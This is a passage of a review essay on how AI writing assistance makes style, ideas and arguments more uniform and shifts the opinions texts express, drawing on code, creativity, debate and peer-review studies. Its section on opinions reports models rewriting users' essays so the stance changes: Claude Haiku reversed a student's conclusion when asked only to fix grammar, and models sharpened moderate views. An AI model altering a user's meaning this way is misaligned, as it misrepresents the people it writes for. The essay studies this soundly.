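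The practical effect could be large where platforms rank messages by toxicity. In a simulation where half the senders polished their messages with Llama, ranking by toxicity flagged 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished. Polishing with another model, Qwen3-14B, kept 94% of the toxicity signal, though it changed 10% of the wording compared with Llama's 36%. Translating messages into German and back changed 21% of the wording and kept 92% of the signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain Llama's result. These tests used only programs as readers, and people might pick up cues that the programs missed.

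### Toward whose style people converge

Two groups can become equally alike in different ways. Both can move halfway, each giving up some of its own style, or one can adopt the other's style and lose its own.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, reports signs of one-sided homogenization. One is the small difference in direction described earlier. Another is that Indian participants had a lower type-token ratio than Americans when both wrote without AI. With suggestions from GPT-4o, the Indian participants' ratio rose to the American level, while the Americans' ratio did not change.

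Some of the change was in content. When participants wrote about their favorite food, the model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for a favorite festival it was always Christmas. Three Indian participants chose sushi when writing with AI, and none did without it. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while an AI-assisted account mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

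Participants had less reason to mention their culture in an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A classifier identified the writer's country from 82.9% of the unaided emails but only 60% of the AI-assisted ones. Always answering "India" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails, since 36 of the 65 writers were Indian, so those emails had lost nearly all the evidence the classifier could use. Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, because errors fell about equally in both countries. The test was small, with one email per person, and the reasons people gave for needing leave may also have differed.

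Sourati and colleagues also found that the changes had a direction. Their classifiers more often labeled rewritten texts as the work of people who were older, male, Democratic, more agreeable and less extraverted than the real writers. This may be a real resemblance, but a classifier whose only options are Democrat and Republican has to assign every text to one of them, even a text that resembles neither. Such texts are a serious possibility, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-edited essays fell in a region that contained no human essays. The results on empathy also depend on what is measured. Sourati and colleagues' classifiers rated the writers of rewritten texts as less empathetic by disposition, while Chen and Chen's rated polished messages as expressing more empathy.

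### When a common style helps

A shared style can remove a disadvantage for people writing in a second language. Papers by scientists outside English-speaking countries caught up in their use of AI-favored words, and these scientists may now face fewer complaints about their English. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's experiment, AI suggestions cut Indian participants' average time per text by 35%, from 278 to 180 seconds, compared with 30% for Americans. But the suggestions suited Indian participants less well, since they accepted more of them, changed them more often and gained less speed from each one.

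Hiding the writer can also be a benefit. Sourati and colleagues call the lost cues "double-edged" because they help psychologists study personality but also help with surveillance and discrimination. They cite research showing that AI systems make racist decisions about people based on dialect. An applicant who expects such prejudice has good reason to want a style that reveals nothing. But the protection is partial. Most traits could still be predicted better than by guessing, and a Republican whose rewritten speech looks like a Democrat's would be misidentified rather than anonymous. Chen and Chen note that polishing messages gives senders some privacy but can hide distress or urgency from someone who would have helped.

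These benefits go to people who use the tools, but some of the harm falls on others. Sourati and colleagues warn that employers may come to favor the polished style and mark down applicants whose writing is more distinctive but less conventional. An applicant who writes without AI could then lose out even though their writing hasn't changed.

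## Variety of ideas and arguments

Variety of content is how much the members of a group differ in the points they make, the reasons they give or the solutions they propose, regardless of wording. Two residents might object to a bus lane in the same polished style but for different reasons, one because it removes parking and the other because it slows ambulances. They could also make the same complaint about parking in different styles, one in slang and the other in legal language.

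Ideas and wording are hard to separate in prose, so Burtch turned to computer code, where a program's method can stay the same while every name in it changes. Burtch studied 61,565 programs that people published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Many of these programs set a random seed, a number that makes steps involving chance repeatable. Programmers can pick almost any number, and many pick 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and about 1.2 points a month after it, reaching 91.9% in May 2026. Programmers clearly converged on the same number, but this was not convergence on an idea, because the number has nothing to do with how a program approaches the problem.

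Programs in the same contest also became more alike in their literal code, but Burtch found no significant convergence in approach. The similarity increased mainly in variable names and in the routine steps that load, rearrange and plot data. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, which most directly reflect a contestant's strategy, did not clearly converge.

### Could the measure have missed a loss of ideas?

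A result of "no significant convergence" can mean that approaches stayed varied or that the test was too weak to detect convergence. Burtch measured contestants' approaches with embeddings from an encoder built for searching code. In a check on 25 artificial programs, the embeddings perfectly separated the five methods the programs used. But contestants who choose the same method can still differ in finer decisions, such as how to fill in missing data, and the check doesn't show whether the embeddings capture those differences.

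The estimates are also imprecise, and on this measure alone, approaches could have converged as much as wording did. Relative to the earlier trend, the average distance between programs fell by 0.0017 a month in wording and 0.0007 a month in approach, with a 95% interval for approach from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. Over the three and a half years to May 2026, these changes add up to a fall of about 9% in wording and, for approach, an interval from a fall of 16% to a rise of about 5%.

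Burtch's other measure, effective rank, provides firmer evidence. It is related to the Vendi score and estimates how many independent directions a contest's programs vary along. In wording, the change in trend removed about a fifth of those directions. In approach, the number rose slightly relative to its earlier trend. The interval allows for the new trend to have removed at most about 3%, though there may also have been a small one-off drop at ChatGPT's release. Burtch computed effective rank without the stretching step used for the distances. In Liu and Shu's tests, that step reversed the result for AI-assisted stories.

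However, contests in which more programs had AI-written comments also had slightly more similar approaches (p = 0.028), an association about half as strong as the one for wording. AI may narrow the range of approaches a little, or people may use it more in contests that have few workable approaches. The evidence supports the claim that approaches converged less than wording, but not that they stayed as varied as before.

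Burtch's explanation is that people delegate only some choices to the model. Contestants tell it which algorithm to use but let it pick the seed and variable names, so only those choices converge. Contestants also have a reason to keep control of the strategy, because a leaderboard rewards those who find something the others missed. If this is right, ideas should converge wherever people let a model choose them.

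College applications may be such a case. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but were closer to one another in meaning. Raters still judged them more creative, apparently because of the vocabulary. An applicant who can't think of a theme may well ask a chatbot for one, which a Kaggle contestant has less reason to do.

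In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but let applicants discuss race in their essays, which may have changed what many of them wrote about. The ruling may therefore explain part of the trends, which were strongest among minority applicants. Three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues are better evidence for AI's role, because they produced the same combination of richer words and narrower ideas.

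### Experiments with writers

The best-known experiment on ideas is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. The website blocked copying and pasting of the ideas, so the stories probably took more plot than phrasing from GPT-4.

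Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than stories by people writing alone. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group from 0 to 100. The score was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. Scores among unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases are about a tenth of that range. Part of each increase comes from the AI-assisted stories being longer. These stories were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers built on those ideas. Offering five ideas instead of one improved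 the ratings but did little to restore variety.

Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke to trace where the similarity comes from. They hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. They accepted one about 70% of the time with either model, and roughly a third of each assisted essay came from the model.

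To compare content, the researchers had another LLM summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points, then grouped points that closely matched. These are the shares of distinct points at two settings, where the looser one treats more points as the same:

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter matching | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Looser matching | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

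Only the drop with InstructGPT was statistically significant. InstructGPT's five suggestions also resembled one another more, with an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. Both models are long obsolete, but the difference is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which tuning on ratings turns a mild preference into near-uniform output.

In this experiment, the loss of variety came from the model's contributions. The writers' own points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, and the phrases they typed were as varied as when they wrote alone. But the points were still matched by shared words, so some of the apparent loss of varied ideas may reflect similar phrasing that remained after summarizing.

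### How large the effect is across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working without it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the pooled effect at d = 0.334, which means that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted score is higher than about 63% of unaided ones. That is a small effect, but a reliable one, and the authors found no sign that selective publication explains it.

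An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated that diversity fell by 0.863 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.398 to 1.328, based on only six results. The newer estimate is less than half as large, and it is the better one to use because it is based on ten times as many results.

The loss of variety was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for an object. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the pooled research also includes studies of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread. Those studies also showed a small loss of variety, but there were few of them, and they have the usual problems of before-and-after comparisons.

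### How everyone can do better while variety falls

AI can make a whole set of stories less original and still raise each story's originality rating, because readers rate one story at a time. A reader of six stories may find a plot twist fresh without knowing that forty other writers used it.

Suppose a council asks ten residents how to slow traffic on a street. Working alone, they come up with ten different ideas, which experts would score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. A chatbot gives everyone who consults it the same idea, which would score 7.

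| | Average score | Best idea | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the chatbot | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Only residents with a worse idea take the chatbot's | 7.3 | 9 | 4 |
| Everyone takes the chatbot's idea | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The average rises whether seven residents take the chatbot's idea or all ten do. The council loses something it badly needs only when residents whose ideas are better than the chatbot's give them up. The harm therefore depends on whether people know when their own idea is good. But in Doshi and Hauser's study, writers were generally poor judges of their own stories, and those who thought little of their work were no more likely to have asked for AI ideas.

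The gains went mostly to the less creative writers. Before the task, everyone took a quick creativity test, listing ten words as unlike one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI-generated ideas raised the novelty of stories by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%. The ideas made little difference to the highest scorers, whose stories were already good.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off when everyone makes it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as more of a population used the same AI system, quality rose and effort fell, but the work as a whole became less varied. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that incentives can spread homogenization even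 where people know that it leaves the group worse off.

Burtch offers limited evidence of that harm from Kaggle, which shows contestants a public score during a contest and ranks them at the end on data they have never seen. Across 129 contests, scores tended to fall further on the hidden data where the published programs were more alike. This is consistent with similar programs sharing the same weaknesses, though contests differ in many other ways.

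A drop in variety is not always bad. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that a model that becomes more accurate and less toxic will also produce a smaller range of answers, and few people would miss the answers it no longer gives. They therefore track which topics a model drops, using proposed solutions to climate change as a test case. Most experiments on writers report how much variety fell but not which ideas were lost.

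### When AI ideas add variety

The clearest contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 844 volunteers looked at a set of examples and then thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, so ideas passed down a chain of 20 people. In other conditions, ChatGPT supplied a few or many of the examples.

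The full set of submitted ideas was more varied than in the control condition when there were many AI examples, but the difference was small or absent when there were few. The ideas were no more creative on average, as scored by a program trained to predict human ratings.

Changes along the chains explain the result. When people saw only other people's ideas, their ideas became more alike. The typical distance between ideas, on a scale where 100 means unrelated, shrank by about 0.4 points with each step, or more than 7 points over a whole chain. With many AI examples, the distance stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's ideas interrupted people's copying of one another.

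This is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's finding, because the two experiments compare AI with different alternatives. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, so AI introduced a common influence. The volunteers in the chains already influenced one another, and AI diluted that influence. Which comparison is more realistic depends on the case. A person drafting a complaint alone is more like the story writers, while someone joining a long online thread is more like the volunteers in the chains. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants only looked at AI ideas and did not ask a model for help or write a text with it.

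Other results suggest that mixing people and AI can preserve variety for a time. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which people and AI took turns over many rounds. The AI-only groups were more varied at first, but the mixed groups were more varied by the end, apparently because the people kept adding new material while the AI preserved what was already there.

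The effect on variety also depends on how the model helps. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), some participants refined their ideas with a model that asked them questions instead of making suggestions, and their ideas became more varied. Suggestions narrowed the range of uses people found for an object but not the range of products they invented. The result with questions fits Burtch's account of delegation, since a person who answers a question still has to supply the idea.

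### Whether the likeness lasts without AI

If people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using a chatbot, that is a form of uptake, because the ideas they come up with on their own have changed, and not only the texts they submit.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports the most direct test, which followed 61 college students. Some used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, while the others worked alone. On days 7 and 30, everyone worked without it. On both days, the ChatGPT group was no longer more creative than the control group, but its ideas were still more alike.

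This finding would be important if it holds up, but 61 students are very few for a claim about how people differ from one another. A handful who settled on the same kind of answer could change how similar the whole group appears. Padmakumar and He's writers, by contrast, showed no change in the text they typed themselves, although that study examined single interactions with a model, not habits that might build up over days. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that tested people after they had stopped using AI and also found some carryover, though Dolan reports that they regard this as preliminary. It is therefore much less certain that people's own ideas become more alike than that AI-assisted texts do.

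### Arguments by models and arguments by people

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays written by LLMs with essays written by people to see how much variety the models offer on questions of public debate. Its figures describe what a model would contribute if people let it choose the argument. They don't show what happens to public debate when people write with AI, because the study did not measure assisted writers.

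The human essays included 1,039 from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series "Room for Debate" and 448 longer ones from *Boston Review*. The researchers gave the same questions to five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. Another LLM extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether each pair of arguments in a debate substantially matched. On 100 test pairs, its verdicts agreed with those of each of two human judges 93% of the time.

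An argument is unique if no other in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate what share would be unique in a random sample of m arguments:

unique rate = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number of others that match a given argument, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing the given argument contains none of its matches. Suppose m is 5 and two of nine writers share an argument, while the other seven each have their own. The two writers' matching arguments each score 35/70, or 0.5, and the others score 1, so the unique rate is 8/9, or 89%. If five models all make the same argument, the rate is zero.

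In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% for humans and 18.4% for the models.

Two features of the *New York Times* comparison widen the gap. The newspaper's editors invited the contributors and presumably looked for people who would disagree, so ordinary writers would probably repeat one another more. The researchers also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which leaves out any variety within a model. The 3.4% therefore shows that different companies' models usually give the same typical answer, though each model may be able to give others.

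For example, in the debate "Are Americans Too Obsessed With Cleanliness?", all five models generated arguments for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease but giving up the anxious pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took much the same position. Others argued that better hand washing would save lives, that the obsession began in the 19th century and advertisers keep it going by playing on social anxieties, that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred and not a neurosis.

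The models included more of the human arguments when the researchers asked for a set of essays as different from one another as possible. In the debate on cleanliness, four of the five models now included the argument for hand washing, and four included the one about advertising. Only one included the argument about religion, and only one included the argument about culture. One also argued that sterility isolates people, which no human contributor had said. Across all the debates, a typical model recovered 50–55% of the distinct human arguments. The five together recovered 73.9%, including nearly all of those several people had made but only 67.8% of those one person had made.

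Models gave less varied reasons than people did, even when told what to argue. Among human essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the supporting points were unique, against 9.1% for the models. The researchers also gave each model a contributor's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked it to write as that person. Even across essays written as different contributors, only 18.4% of a model's supporting points were unique. People tended to cite a particular case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models wrote that "research indicates" something. Asking models to write as contributors is the closest the study comes to testing assisted writing, but a real writer could also supply reasons and reject the model's.

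Experiments suggest that ideas are much more varied when people write with a model than when the model works alone. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, writers took around 40% of their key points from the model, yet the share of distinct points fell by only a few percentage points. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas generated by GPT-3 and GPT-4 with human ideas in five datasets and found the models' ideas less diverse in every one, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Even the smallest gap exceeds the pooled effect of 0.334 for people working with AI. The studies measure variety in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a smaller effect makes sense for people working with AI because they select, change and add to what a model gives them.

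Kim and colleagues also found a possible reason why models settle on common arguments. They tested two reward models, programs that predict which answers people will prefer and that developers can use to tune LLMs. Each rated essays with a common argument higher than essays with a unique one in roughly 66–75% of debates. Common arguments may be better on average, and the study did not assess whether any argument was sound. But tuning an LLM with such a reward model would still push it toward common arguments.

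The models' essays also took a strong stance less often. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays strongly supported one side, compared with 76.1% of human essays. When the models were asked for variety, their essays split between the two sides about as evenly as the human ones, but only 66.4% took a strong stance. An LLM assigned these labels, and a human judge gave the same label to only 14 of 20 essays, so the size of the gap is less certain than the counts of matching arguments.

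## Opinions as the assisted text expresses them

The opinion a text expresses can differ from the one its writer holds, as when the AI-improved letter made an angry resident sound only mildly opposed to the bus lane. People also misstate their opinions without AI, by writing clumsily or leaving things out, so the important question is whether AI makes the mismatch larger or smaller.

### How readers judge writers who used AI

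The most thorough evidence comes from five linked studies by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from only the rating, only the reasons or only the participant's paragraph.

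The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. Then 10,017 other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. The main comparison is between two texts by the same person, so differences between people who do and don't like AI can't explain the results. It leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version.

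| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also judged the AI-assisted writers to be better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The effects were similar across the three models but depended on what the model was given. Across the 20 attributes scored out of 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only the rating, 10.2 when it saw the list of reasons, and about 5 or 6 when it revised a full paragraph.

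Writers also seemed more alike. Ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less than ratings of unaided ones on 22 of the 29 attributes. For perceived confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% drop in variance. AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure, but by only 2.6 for those who already seemed very sure. Part of that difference would appear even without AI, because writers whose first paragraph readers happened to underrate will usually score higher on a second try. Scores near the top of a scale also have less room to vary.

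Writers can seem more extreme in their opinions and, at the same time, more alike in how sure and well informed they sound. If supporters and opponents of a policy both seem more extreme, the gap between their apparent opinions grows.

Two further studies tested whether the altered impressions affect what readers do. In a game with real money, 802 new readers could pass up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and the author might return some of it. They passed 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. Among another 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than unaided ones did. Both effects were largest for the pairs of paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion and not from AI help as such. But AI changes weak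 writing most, so those pairs probably also contained the worst human paragraphs, which would be the easiest to improve on.

### Warnings, instructions and a partial remedy

Writers did not want to seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. Röttger and colleagues therefore tested whether a warning would make writers more careful. They showed some of 669 new writers a notice, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the notice before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

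The researchers take this as evidence that people don't accept such text out of ignorance, which goes a little far. A writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate still can't tell how strangers will read a particular paragraph. Showing writers the impressions readers had formed of them would be a stronger test.

In a study where models worked only from lists of reasons, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced this only to 6.2 points, a difference that could be chance. Generating several paragraphs and automatically selecting the one whose predicted stance was closest to that of the writer's own text cut the effect to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also added less of the clarity and confidence that writers liked. Readers tend to see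 clear, confident writers as more extreme, so it is hard to make writers seem less extreme without also making them seem less clear and confident.

### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiment, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and an LLM judged whether each essay argued that it does, argued that it doesn't or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 people who relied heavily on AI than among the 45 who had none. This is a relative increase, so a share of 40%, for example, would rise to about 68%.

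The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but the reported test compares only the heavy users with the control group.

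The questionnaire before the task did not ask participants what they thought about money and happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but without a record of those opinions, the essays could equally have been accurate. Their inference has some indirect support, because heavy users felt that their essays were much less in their own voice. These users were still as satisfied with their essays as the control group was.

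The models revised all 86 student essays on self-driving cars, so self-selection can't explain the changes. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku returned a version in which the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. This reverses the student's comparison and turns a doubt about the cars into a question of when to introduce them. Abdulhai and colleagues say the edits generally pushed essays toward supporting self-driving cars, but they illustrate this with examples and do not count how many conclusions changed.

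Their claim that even minimal edits alter meaning is weaker than it sounds, because the request they call "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allows large changes. With one encoder, Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved essays by 0.24 to 0.35 units under this request, but by only about 0.04 to 0.05 when asked to revise for grammar. So a narrow request preserves meaning much better than a broad one, though the Claude example shows that it doesn't always do so.

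### Does AI sharpen opinions or soften them?

The two results may differ because of what the model was told. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's view in some form, and a model told to argue for a position may argue too strongly. In the happiness experiment, participants could simply type in the question, and a model given no position may hedge. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model answered that the relationship is "complex and multifaceted" and that money doesn't guarantee happiness.

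There is good evidence for the sharpening half. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, told nine LLMs to argue for one of five stances on 112 debate propositions: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. A separate call to the same model then read the argument, without seeing the instruction, and picked the stance it expressed. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

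| Stance the model was told to express | Share of arguments read as that stance |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The models almost always preserved strong opinions but rarely preserved moderate ones. Averaged over all five stances, no model preserved the original opinion more than 69% of the time. Having GPT-5.4 check its work and put more effort into reasoning helped most, raising its average from 59% to 77.5%. Even then, it turned moderate views into strong ones in 11.9% of all runs. Only two of the five starting stances are moderate, so this is about 30% of the runs that began with a moderate view.

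Some of the sharpening may occur when the second call reads the argument, not when the first call writes it. Liu and colleagues had people read the arguments for one proposition, and the comparison suggests that both steps contribute. People did all the reading in Röttger and colleagues' study, so its results are an important complement. Not every model shows this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B preserved "agree" 77% of the time and "agree strongly" only 37%.

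Röttger and colleagues found the largest effect on extremity when the model worked from a list of reasons. If the model only exaggerated whatever stance it was given, a bare rating should have produced the most extreme text. Perhaps a list leaves out the qualifications that the same person would include in a paragraph, and the model adds more argument for the same side instead.

The evidence for hedging is more limited. It comes mainly from the self-selected heavy users and from the finding in *Argument Collapse* that models given open debate questions took strong stances less often than human essayists. The topics also differ. "It depends" is a natural answer to "Does money lead to happiness?", while a proposition such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory calls for a yes or no.

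The re-edited essays include a few examples of both tendencies. One student set out the arguments on each side before supporting self-driving cars, and GPT-5-mini shortened the objections and called continued deployment "the responsible course". Another student's paragraph only described Google's research, and Gemini added that the cars present "a complex dual potential". A proper test would randomly give the model either the question alone or the question with the writer's view, and have people judge the results.

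### Changed judgments in peer review

A reviewer's opinion of a paper affects whether a conference accepts it, so the stakes are higher than in a paid writing task. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews from ICLR 2026. Each pair had two reviews of the same paper, one that Pangram's detector classified as human-written and one that it classified as AI-generated. According to the abstract, the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages in the text are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of only 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

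They also had an LLM label up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. The published percentages are shares of all possible labels, three per review, so the table multiplies them by three to give shares of reviews:

| Criterion | Human-written reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
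| Impact, as a strength | 3% | 2% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |

The clearest difference is that AI reviews complain about unclear writing less than half as often as human reviews do. An LLM can process a badly organized paper without getting lost or tired, so it may miss a problem that human readers would notice. The evidence that AI reviews neglect a paper's significance is weaker, since the share mentioning relevance was lower by three percentage points and the share mentioning impact by less than one. Some reviews labeled AI-generated were probably human judgments that an LLM had heavily polished, in which case the true differences are larger.

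Other studies support a small rise in scores. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper across 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews scored papers without signs of AI writing 0.24 points higher and papers with them 0.34 points higher. Almost all of the difference came from weak papers. AI-assisted reviews scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on papers that another reviewer had given 3 or lower, and there was no difference for the best papers.

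When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it inflated scores far more, by 1.6 to 2.2 points for ICLR 2025. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality. Reviewers who submit AI-assisted reviews give scores much closer to human ones, so most of these reviewers presumably set the score themselves or correct the model's.

Baumann and colleagues also found that scores from AI-generated reviews distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones less accurately than human scores do. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from ICLR 2026, the average human score would rank them correctly about 82% of the time and the average AI score 71%. This comparison favors the human scores, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones and averaging more scores reduces noise. AI reviews of different papers were also slightly more alike in their text, with a mean cosine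 similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for human reviews.

The studies only partly agree about criteria. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, found that AI-assisted reviews mentioned clarity and originality less often at ICLR, but found little change at NeurIPS, where nearly all the public reviews are of accepted papers. Their unassisted reviews came from earlier years, so some of the difference may reflect changes in the field. How often a review mentioned any criterion was almost unrelated to its score, so a shift in what reviewers discuss need not change their verdict. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes an official trial of AI reviews at AAAI, another large AI conference. It reports that the AI had trouble judging which problems were important, but that survey respondents preferred its reviews to human ones on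 several criteria, including technical accuracy.

The comparisons of submitted reviews are all observational. Reviewers who use AI may be short of time or unsure of the subject, and might have been lenient without it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, the organizers randomly switched 1,686 to reviewers who could not use LLMs. The other 15,191 could have reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. Scores on a six-point scale averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively.

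This rules out a large effect of the policy, but it is a weaker test of the effect of AI use because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted to a forbidden use. Kim and colleagues also ran samples of the reviews through Pangram, which classified 59% as human-written for papers switched to the ban and 37% for the others. The policy therefore changed AI involvement in only about 22 reviews out of 100.

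If AI raised the score of each of those 22 reviews by 0.2 points, roughly equivalent on this scale to the larger gap that Sharma and colleagues found, the overall average would rise by only 0.04 points. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.02 to +0.05, so the experiment is compatible with either that effect or none. It is not compatible with an effect close to a full point on ICLR's scale, at least for the kinds of AI use that the policy affected.

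### When is a difference a distortion?

Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for any systematic difference between how readers see a person's own text and how they see the AI-assisted version. But the writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those, or a third of all cases, they said it was because it reflected their opinion better. They had just written their own paragraph, so they weren't simply avoiding work, and they know better than anyone what they think.

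Whether the AI version misstates them more depends on the held opinion. Write h for the opinion the person holds, u for what readers infer from the unaided text and a for what they infer from the assisted text. The shift is a − u, while the change in error is

|a − h| − |u − h|

Suppose a writer's support for a policy is 70 out of 100. If readers put it at 60 from her own paragraph and 72 from the AI version, the error falls from 10 points to 2, so the AI version conveys her opinion more accurately. If they put it at 70 from her own paragraph and 82 from the AI version, the shift is also 12 points, but the AI version overstates support that her own paragraph conveyed accurately.

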